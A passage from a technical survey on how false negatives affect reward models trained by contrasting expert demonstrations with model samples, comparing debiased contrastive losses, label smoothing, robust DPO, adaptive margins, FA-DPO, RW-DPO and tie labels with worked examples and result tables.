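| No correction | 5.91 | 1.16 |
| Correction with α = 0.3 | 3.79 | 0.87 |
| Correction with α = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Correction with α = 0.6 | −1.53 | −0.82 |
| Only the bad samples, each counted twice | 1.47 | 0.43 |

With the correct α, the calculation is (5.91 − 4 × 0.5 × 2.72) / 0.5 = 0.95. This is below the 1.47 that the bad samples alone would give, because the correction uses the demonstration's reward of 1.0 for both good samples, but one has a reward of only 0.9. Dividing by 1 − α then doubles the error.

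At α = 0.6, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a sum of exponentials, so the loss uses the floor instead. Slightly above α = 0.63, the loss without a floor would require the logarithm of a negative number.

The correction lowers the loss, but training still pushes down the rewards of the good samples. The next table shows how strongly one training step would push each response's reward up (+) or down (−) if each reward could change independently.

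| Response | No correction | Correction with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | +0.69 | +3.22 |
| Good sample, reward 1.0 | −0.31 | −1.48 |
| Good sample, reward 0.9 | −0.28 | −1.34 |
| Each bad sample | −0.04 | −0.20 |

The correction multiplies the downward push on the good and bad samples by the same factor, almost five, and compensates by pushing the demonstration up more. If the reward model treats the good samples and the demonstration as the same kind of response, the net push on them is +0.40, compared with +0.09 without the correction. Using only the bad samples would give +0.35, so the correction works well in this case.

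If the good samples have a style of their own, raising the demonstration's reward doesn't raise theirs. In the three-type example with the strong generator and the correct α of 0.60, suppose the other two types have equal rewards. The estimate reaches zero once the reward for the expert's style is 0.68 higher than theirs. The floor then applies, and the loss no longer pushes apart the rewards of good and bad responses in the model's style.

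### Why a reward has no natural floor

In representation learning, the floor is e^(−1/t). The similarity between two vectors is their cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, divided by t, so its exponential is never smaller than e^(−1/t). The average over the true negatives cannot be smaller either, so any estimate below that value must be wrong.

A reward usually has no lower limit, so no such value exists. Its zero point is also arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the uncorrected loss unchanged but changes the effect of a fixed floor. With t = 1 and K = 4, the floor on the negative term is 4 × e^(−1) = 1.47. If every reward in the example were lower by 2, the uncorrected negative term would be 0.80, so the floor would apply even without subtraction, and if every reward were higher by 2, the floor would be negligible.

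A fixed floor also lets the reward model lower the loss without learning anything about quality. While the floor applies, the samples no longer affect the loss, which becomes log(1 + K e^(−1/t) / exp(r(y))). The model can then reduce the loss towards zero by raising every reward together.

One solution is to restrict the reward to a range such as −1 to 1. In the example, the floor would then already apply at α = 0.5 and raise the negative term from 0.95 to 1.47. That value happens to be exactly right because both bad samples have the lowest possible reward. But the developer has to choose the range, and this one caps the reward gap at 2.

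Another solution is to set the floor relative to the demonstration, at exp(r(y) − m) for some constant m. Shifting all the rewards would then make no difference, and a prompt at the floor would contribute no gradient. Here too, someone has to choose m, because the method doesn't determine its value.

### One demonstration per prompt

Chuang and colleagues prove a bound on the error from using a finite number of examples, assuming similarities are bounded. The part of the bound that comes from having only M positives is proportional to α / ((1 − α)√M). In a balanced set of ten image classes, α is 0.1 and the factor α/(1 − α) is 0.11. For a generator with α = 0.6, the factor is 1.5, and it would take about 180 demonstrations per prompt to make this part of the bound as small as it is with one positive at α = 0.1.

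The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but a correction that works with one positive when a tenth of the negatives are false could be very noisy when most are false. Image researchers can easily create more positives by altering the same picture, whereas a developer would need an expert to write more answers to the same prompt.

### Hard negatives are often good samples

The loss pushes down each sample in proportion to exp(r), so it concentrates on samples with high rewards. Without the correction, the two good samples in the example receive 88% of the total downward push, compared with 80% when averaging four separate pairwise losses.

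Many researchers want this concentration because the model learns most from negatives it still confuses with positives. *DynamicPO* (2026), a method for recommendation systems, aims to focus training on negatives that the model finds about as likely as the positive, or more likely. This is sensible if the labels are right, but with a strong generator, most of the false negatives should also be in this group.

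*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) weights each negative by the exponential of β times its similarity to the data point it is compared with. If rewards replaced similarities, the good samples' share of the total weight in the example would rise from 50% at β = 0 to 88% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 2. Because the hardest negatives are also the most likely to be false, Robinson and colleagues combine the weighting with debiasing.

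They trained on STL10 with hard sampling, debiasing, both or neither. Using both gave the highest accuracy, and each technique alone improved on the baseline by about the same amount. So hard sampling can help even when some negatives are false, and correcting for them adds to the benefit.

A larger β didn't always help, though. When Robinson and colleagues used the true labels to choose the positives, accuracy rose with β and then levelled off. With ordinary positives, which are altered copies of one image, a large β reduced accuracy. They suggest that such copies represent the class poorly, so the correction removes only part of the false negatives' contribution. A single demonstration probably has the same weakness, because it is only one of many good answers.

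The correction also seems too weak for weighted negatives. It still subtracts the original share of false negatives, although the weighting has increased that share. In the reward example with β = 1, the estimated average of exp(r) over the bad samples would be 1.92 instead of the true 0.37. This error cannot have been decisive in the image experiments, since a large β worked well with true positives. It could matter more when half the samples are good.

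Robinson and colleagues report that combining debiasing with hard sampling caused numerical problems in their experiments on sentences, so they left debiasing out. Their evidence for combining the two therefore doesn't include text.

### Why α should depend on the prompt

A model may answer nearly every simple arithmetic question correctly but fail on most proofs. Suppose α, the fraction of the model's samples that are good, is 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, and the developer uses the average, 0.5, for every prompt. If good responses have a reward of 1 and bad ones −1, the average of exp(r) over the bad samples should be 0.37 on both halves.

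| Prompts | True α | Average of exp(r), all samples | Estimate for bad samples with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 2.48 | 2.25 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.60 | −1.51 |

On the easy prompts, the correction leaves the negative term about six times too large, so most of the false negatives' contribution remains. On the hard prompts, the estimate is negative and is replaced by the floor. The samples then have no effect on training, even though nearly all the negative labels on these prompts are right.

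In *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of using a constant correction for medical images. Their bound on the error includes a term proportional to the average of |1/(1 − α_used) − 1/(1 − α_true)|. In the example, this difference is 8 for the easy prompts and 0.9 for the hard ones, so misjudging α adds more to this bound where the model is already good.

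One experiment used a version of CIFAR10, an image dataset, with some images removed from half the classes, which made false negatives rarer for those classes. Using each class's true share of the data to correct the loss consistently gave better accuracy than using either of two constants or no correction. The advantage disappeared as the classes became nearly equal in size.

They then trained on 234,073 chest X-rays with their reports. A larger constant improved classification of common conditions but made it harder to match images with rare descriptions. Wang, Liu and colleagues instead estimated each report sentence's share from the probability a language model gave the sentence, since common descriptions are more likely to have false negatives. In the table, a higher classification score is better, and a lower median rank means the correct match appeared nearer the top of the search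 results.

| Correction | Classification score (AUC) | Median rank of the correct match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 115 |
| Constant, 0.05 | 0.80 | 104 |
| Constant, 0.10 | 0.85 | 111 |
| Estimated for each sentence | 0.86 | 104 |

The estimate matched or beat both constants on each measure, which supports varying the correction. But the estimation method doesn't carry over to rewards, because a sentence's frequency is weak evidence of how often a generator answers a prompt well.

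Estimating α for a prompt requires judging some of its samples. If a program can judge them, the developer can drop the good samples and needs no correction. As a compromise, people could judge a few samples from each type of prompt, and the developer could use one α per type, much as Kobayashi and colleagues use a separate α for each medical finding.

### The missing test on learned rewards

No published work seems to have tested the debiased loss on a reward learned from demonstrations. The evidence for the correction, for hard sampling and for sample-specific shares comes from representation learning. Chuang and colleagues included control tasks, but they used the loss to learn vector representations of camera images, and the reward came from the environment.

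Some work on imitation comes close. *RAIL* (2026) trains a student policy from a teacher with a one-against-many loss that counts identical observations in a batch as positives. It uses this loss to align the teacher's and student's representations, not to learn a reward. Yan and colleagues compared a debiased loss with ordinary cross-entropy in the second step of TAILO, but both losses classify individual states. Żołna and colleagues showed in the grid world that false negatives harm a learned reward, but they didn't test this correction.

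The closest use of the uncorrected loss with language models is in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the preferred responses from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and compared each one with two samples from the initial model. Their method averaged 62.84 on seven benchmarks, versus 61.79 for supervised fine-tuning and 57.80 for SPIN with the same samples.

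Guo and colleagues told the model to be an unhelpful assistant so that its samples would be worse. This lowers α directly, leaving less to correct, but it may also add a source cue if deliberately unhelpful answers have a recognisable style. Performance fell when they used four samples instead of two, and they suspect overfitting. False negatives might also contribute, because a larger group is more likely to include a good sample and the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring samples.

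Guo and colleagues' derivation also gives a reason not to debias, similar to the first section's argument for lowering the rewards of samples even when they are good. Their loss starts from a sum over every possible answer, which the samples help estimate. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards for reasoning steps, describes using policy samples in the same way. The sum should include good answers, so subtracting them would bias the estimate. Debiasing therefore makes sense when the goal is to measure quality, but not when it is to imitate the expert.

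Spreadsheet formulas would suit a direct test, because a developer can run the samples to find the true α for each prompt. The developer could train one reward with the uncorrected loss, one with the correct samples removed and one with the debiased loss, then compare how well each ranks new formulas. Training a fourth reward with the debiased loss and a single average α would show how much the prompt-specific values matter.

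## Label smoothing, noise-corrected losses and margins

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so large preference datasets contain many doubtful labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among people who labelled data for OpenAI. Researchers have responded by softening the labels, correcting the loss for an assumed error rate, or changing the reward gap that the loss requires.

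A developer could apply any of these changes to pairs of demonstrations and samples. The studies that introduced them used preference data, where labeling errors have other causes, so their results are only indirect evidence about false negatives.

### Smoothing gives every pair the same target

Let Δ be the demonstration's reward minus the sample's reward. Label smoothing treats the label as right with probability 1 − ε, which gives the loss

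−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

With the reward that is implicit in a policy's probabilities, this is conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε). Setting it to zero gives the target gap

Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε).

The target gap is 2.20 at ε = 0.1, 0.85 at ε = 0.3 and zero at ε = 0.5. The ordinary loss has ε = 0 and no finite target, so a wider gap always lowers the loss.

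Smoothing doesn't identify the false negatives, because every pair gets the same target. At ε = 0.1, the target is 2.20 whether the sample is as good as the demonstration or nonsense. Suppose the developer knows that 60% of the samples are as good as the demonstrations. The labels for those pairs should be a coin toss, so their error rate is 0.5 and the average over all pairs is 0.3. Setting ε to 0.3 gives a target of 0.85, which is too large for the good samples and too small for the bad ones.

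The cap does help against memorisation, because it stops a flexible reward model from widening every gap without limit. When Wang and colleagues trained on the tenth of their data with the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly fell towards zero while the validation loss rose. They concluded that the model was learning surface patterns. Smoothing prevented this and improved performance. Pairs with obvious source cues are probably also easy to separate by surface patterns.

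When the reward is implicit in the policy, the cap can be very loose. In the earlier example, self-play fine-tuning raised the odds of "leaves" against "departs", although both were correct. With a weight of 0.1 on the log-probabilities, a target of 2.20 still lets those odds grow by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. At ε = 0.3, the factor is about 4,800.

Smoothing also shrinks the reward gap between good and bad responses. In the three-type example with the strong generator and unlimited data, ε = 0.1 reduces the gap between good responses in the two styles from 3.75 to 1.95, but it also reduces the gap between good and bad responses in the model's style from 0.47 to 0.21. Relative to quality, style therefore affects the reward at least as much as before.

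### Correcting for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from a specific model of the errors. Each label is a true preference that has been reversed, or flipped, with the same probability ε, whatever the responses say. If L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) is the ordinary loss, their robust loss is

[(1 − ε) L(Δ) − ε L(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

Label smoothing adds a weighted loss for the reversed label, while robust DPO subtracts one. At ε = 0.1, robust DPO multiplies the loss for the observed label by 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the reversed label. At ε = 0.4, these weights are 3 and 2.

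The subtraction makes the average loss equal to what it would be with correct labels. Suppose the reward gap is 1 in favour of the truly better response. The ordinary loss is 0.313 with the correct label and 1.313 with the flipped one. At ε = 0.1, the robust loss is 0.188 with the correct label and 1.438 with the flipped one. The average robust loss over nine correct labels and one flipped label is (9 × 0.188 + 1.438)/10 = 0.313, the same as the ordinary loss when all ten labels are correct.

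The correction needs more data as ε rises. Chowdhury and colleagues derive a bound under which getting the same guarantee as with clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The factor grows without limit as ε approaches 0.5, where the labels are random and no correction can recover the preference.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, where GPT-2 had to continue a review in a positive tone. They flipped 40% of 10,000 training labels and scored the results with the sentiment model that had supplied the true preferences. The table shows the average scores, and the goal is to match the clean-label result. For the last column, they trained a separate reward model with each loss, then used it for reinforcement learning.

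| Training | Direct optimisation of the policy | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flipped labels, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Flipped labels, smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flipped labels, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The robust loss did best in both versions. Smoothing helped the separate reward model but not the directly optimised policy. This mixed result is plausible because smoothing doesn't correct flipped labels. When 40% of labels are flipped, the ordinary loss has its minimum at a gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for a response that should always win. Smoothing with ε = 0.4 reduces that gap to 0.08. The smaller gap leaves little signal, although it may also keep the reward model from fitting the errors.

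On Anthropic's dialogues, where the true error rate is unknown, robust DPO raised Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. The comparison with conservative DPO may favour robust DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, because they chose ε = 0.1 as the best value for robust DPO and used it for both.

### Why false negatives are not random flips

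Random flips cannot explain a false negative that is exactly as good as the demonstration. If people compared the two responses many times, each would win half the time, and flipping some of those labels at random would not change that. In demonstration-contrast training, the demonstration is always labelled the winner, which random flips would not produce at any value of ε. The film-review experiment had no such ties because Chowdhury and colleagues removed every pair whose scores differed by 0.1 or less.

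When a sample is better than the demonstration, the pair's label is certain to be flipped. This violates robust DPO's assumption that every pair's label is right more than half the time.

The errors are also systematic. Cues to whether a sample came from the expert or the model predict its label, so more data only makes those cues easier to learn, whereas random flips tend to cancel over many pairs.

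Robust DPO can make this worse. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the ordinary update weight of σ(−Δ), so at ε = 0.1 the weight never falls below 0.125, however large the reward gap Δ already is. The extra weight makes sense if labels flip at random, because opposing labels eventually balance it. But in the three-type example, a good expert-style response beats a good model-style one in 98% of their comparisons, and with a true flip rate of 10%, no response could win more than 90%. Because the win rate exceeds 90%, the robust loss has no minimum, and the reward gap for style grows without limit.

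### Requiring a larger gap

A target margin m changes the loss to −log σ(Δ − m). Training then pushes harder on a pair until the gap Δ is well above m. The margin can be fixed across pairs or adaptive, varying with the apparent strength of each preference.

The table shows how the weight of an update depends on the current gap. A negative value means that training narrows the gap.

| Loss | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2.20 | Gap of 4 |
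|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Robust, ε = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Two equally good responses should receive the same reward. The ordinary loss already pushes their rewards apart, and a margin of 1 increases the initial push by almost half. To produce the required gap, the reward model has to rely on some difference between the responses, which may be only wording or layout.

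An adaptive margin could be small for pairs of equal quality, but a margin of zero only restores the ordinary loss. The margin must be strongly negative to make such a pair nearly harmless. For example, the initial weight is 0.10 at m = −2.20.

### Finding wrong labels by a vote

In 2024, Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to treat pairs differently according to how reliable their labels seemed. They trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic preference data in different orders and averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average, even though they had trained on the opposite label.

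To check this measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels for the 500 pairs with the largest average gap, 54.4% for pairs with an average gap near zero, and 16.4% for the 500 pairs with the lowest average gap. GPT-4 is not a perfect judge, but the trend is strong.

They then trained separate reward models on different parts of the data. Models trained on the fifth of the pairs with the lowest averages did worse than guessing, and flipping the labels on those pairs improved the models. Models trained on the next fifth were right about half the time.

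Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive margin equal to the average gap, alone and together with flipping or smoothing the suspicious labels. The margin alone did not correct for the wrong labels. Like the ordinary loss, it gave unstable accuracy on the validation pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, and the rewards trained with either loss led to rapid, erratic changes in the policy during reinforcement learning without a penalty for leaving the initial model. Training was steadier with each of the three methods that flipped or smoothed suspicious labels. Their curves therefore support a narrower claim than their recommendation of adaptive margins for nearly all preference data.

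Voting needs only the dataset, so a developer could try it on demonstrations and samples. But it relies on most labels being right, so that the models learn to predict quality and their predictions differ from the wrong labels. If ten models all learn the same cue for telling demonstrations from samples, their predictions will match each other and the wrong labels.

In the three-type example, 42.5% of the strong generator's pairs contain a good expert-style demonstration and a good model-style sample. With enough data, all ten models give these pairs a gap of about 3.75, almost as large as the 4.22 for a good expert-style demonstration and a bad sample. The vote contradicts the label in only 4% of pairs, and in most of those the demonstration is bad. Voting could therefore help a developer find poor demonstrations, but it would mark as reliable the false negatives that teach the reward model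 about style.

### Margins from the model's own reward gap

In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) update the margins during training without a separate group of models. Their method, γ-PO, raises the margin for pairs with a large current gap and lowers it for pairs with a small one. A penalty keeps the margins from moving too far from a common value. Sun and colleagues show that the method resembles label smoothing with a larger ε for pairs that are hard for the model to separate.

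To build their preference data, they generated five responses per prompt with the model being trained, scored them with an existing reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They applied γ-PO to SimPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed margin. The table gives the average of three win rates for Mistral-7B, in per cent, with different shares of the labels flipped at random.

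| Flipped labels | Fixed margin | Fixed margin and smoothing | Dynamic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 27.1 | 29.0 |
| 10% | 24.9 | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| 20% | 23.1 | 24.1 | 24.7 |

Sun and colleagues call the middle method robust, but their formula adds the loss for the reversed label instead of subtracting it, so it is label smoothing.

Dynamic margins scored highest in every row, but the evidence that they handle wrong labels especially well is weaker. They beat the fixed margin by 2.1 points without added label flips, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20%, so their advantage didn't grow with the noise. With added flips, they beat smoothing by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Such small differences could easily be chance, because the standard error of one of the three win rates was about 1.4 points in the experiment without added flips.

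Dynamic margins could make a reward model rely more on source cues when it trains on demonstration-sample pairs. γ-PO treats a large reward gap as a sign that the label is reliable. If the reward model has learned to prefer the expert's style, a good sample in the model's style will have a large gap, so γ-PO will raise the pair's margin and training will lower the sample's score more strongly. It would penalize a good sample less only if the sample resembled the demonstration. The γ-PO experiments avoided this problem because both responses in each pair came from the same model and a separate reward model chose the winner.

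### Comparing one preference with another

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) get margins from new judgements. An annotator sees two labelled pairs and decides which pair has the larger gap in quality between the preferred response and the other one. They argue that people make this comparison more consistently than they assign numerical ratings.

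Let Δ_strong be the current gap in the pair with the stronger preference and Δ_weak the gap in the other pair. The loss is

−log σ(Δ_strong − m), with m = Δ_weak.

The method computes the margin m from a slowly updated copy of the model and keeps it between zero and a chosen maximum. Training treats m as a constant, so each comparison changes the rewards only in the stronger pair. Without this restriction, the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

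Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. They first derived the comparisons from the dataset's scores, then had GPT-4.1-mini make them for 5,000 preferences. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. Win rate is the percentage of times the model beats DPO without a margin, as judged by a larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Margin | Accuracy, comparisons from scores | Win rate, comparisons from scores | Accuracy, GPT-4.1-mini | Win rate, GPT-4.1-mini |
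|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | – | 62.8 | – |
| Fixed at 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 61.5 | 53.1 |
| Difference in scores | 71.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| Compared preferences, random pairing | 71.1 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Compared preferences, equal representation | 80.0 | 57.8 | – | – |

With random pairing, strong preferences are more often the stronger member of a comparison and influence training more. The version with equal representation compares every preference with two weaker ones, so weak preferences count as much as strong ones. It ranked more test pairs correctly, mainly where the two responses were close in quality, but its policy won less often. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to weak, noisy preferences. A false negative would usually be such a preference.

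Random pairing could therefore suit demonstration-sample pairs well. Suppose an annotator compares a pair whose sample is as good as its demonstration with a pair whose sample is clearly bad. The equal pair should have the weaker preference, so it supplies a margin near zero but causes no update to its own rewards. If the samples in both pairs are as good as the demonstrations, the annotator can declare a tie, and Chittepu and colleagues discard ties. False negatives would then rarely lower the rewards of good samples, provided the annotator judges quality and not style.

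This benefit comes from the annotator, since you can't tell from the demonstrations alone which preferences are weak. The same person or model could judge whether each sample is as good as its demonstration, and the developer could then drop the false negatives.

### Estimating an error rate for each pair

Two recent methods try to correct individual labels using only the training data. FA-DPO, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose, estimates a separate flip probability ε for each pair. If p is the model's probability that the labelled winner is better, the loss is

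−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

When ε is zero, this is the ordinary loss. When ε is 0.5, the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 training moves in the opposite direction. A logistic regression predicts ε from the responses' lengths, probabilities under the model and rewards. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy.

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO by flipping labels according to features of the responses instead of at random. The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked correctly.

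| Dataset | Flipped labels | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | None | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| HH_Golden | None | 98.9 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| HH_Golden | 20% | 83.5 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 98.8 |

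Conservative and robust DPO, which use one error rate for every pair, gave little protection at a 40% error rate, while FA-DPO's performance hardly dropped. This is good evidence that a single rate is not enough when errors depend on the content. But the test favours FA-DPO, because another logistic model created the flips, reversing a label whenever its predicted probability was high enough. Xu and colleagues gave FA-DPO only the length features in these tests to make the match less exact. They also removed UltraFeedback pairs with similar scores before adding flips, so the experiment included few ties.

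HH_Golden is closest to demonstration-contrast training, because its preferred and rejected responses come from clearly different distributions. Ordinary DPO ranks almost 99% of its clean pairs correctly, which suggests the two sources are easy to tell apart. With 10% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO's win rate against the initial model fell from 87.0% to 34.1%, while FA-DPO's was 88.9%.

FA-DPO could do this because the flips left pairs whose labels contradicted the usual pattern. Data made up only of demonstration-sample pairs contain no such contradictions, because the demonstration is always labeled as better. If the model can clearly tell demonstrations from samples, it can fit every label by giving the expert's style a high reward and setting ε near zero. The labels therefore provide no evidence for raising ε when a sample is good.

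*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) identifies likely label errors from the model's disagreement with the labels, rather than from features. The method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight w, which replaces 1 − ε in the loss above. A weight of 1 treats the label as correct, ½ makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. Training starts with ordinary DPO. RW-DPO then lowers the weights of pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts, relative to the typical spread of the reward gaps, and trains the policy again. All other pairs keep a weight of exactly 1.

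When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, RW-DPO's win rate didn't fall as that share rose. RW-DPO also had a higher win rate than DPO trained without the added flips, perhaps because it corrected errors already in the data. However, it only matched the strongest recent method they tested.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on detecting flipped labels when each pair has only one label. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, even someone who knows the true rewards must misclassify a fraction 1/(1 + e^|d|) of labels, where d is the true reward gap. The error is 10% for a gap of 2.20 and 50% for a gap of zero, where the label contains no information about whether it was flipped.

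When source cues are clear, a reward model's estimate of the gap between two responses doesn't measure quality, so it can't be relied on to reveal a tie. In the three-type example, 42.5% of pairs match two good responses in different styles. The model's predictions agree with the labels on these pairs, so RW-DPO keeps them at full weight. The method assumes that most labels are right and that the initial fit points in roughly the correct direction, but a strong generator can make both assumptions false.

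### Teaching the reward model that a pair is tied

Smoothing becomes much more useful when someone can identify the tied pairs. The developer can then set ε = 0.5 for those pairs alone, which gives them a target reward gap of zero. If the reward model has learned to prefer the expert's style, training on a tied pair narrows the gap between its two responses. FA-DPO and RW-DPO can give a doubtful pair no influence, but they don't use it as evidence that the two responses are equally good.

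Marking pairs as ties can have a very different effect from giving them zero weight. In the three-type example with the strong generator, suppose a judge marks every pair of good responses as a tie and leaves the other labels alone. The gap between good and bad responses in the model's style rises from 0.47 to 2.39, and the gap between good responses in the two styles falls from 3.75 to 0.18. Giving the same pairs zero weight would change neither gap, because the original log ratios still fit all the remaining pairs. Those include the 3% of pairs in which a bad demonstration is labelled better than a good sample. A competent judge should notice these too, and the developer could reverse or drop them.

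The judge must assess quality without relying on who wrote the response. RARO's critic fails this condition because it is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer. Running a spreadsheet formula and checking its result meets the condition, except that a wrong formula can give the right result by chance. For open-ended text, a person or a separately trained model would have to compare the two responses. This produces ordinary preference labels with a tie option, so a developer who collects them for every pair no longer needs to assume that the demonstration is better.
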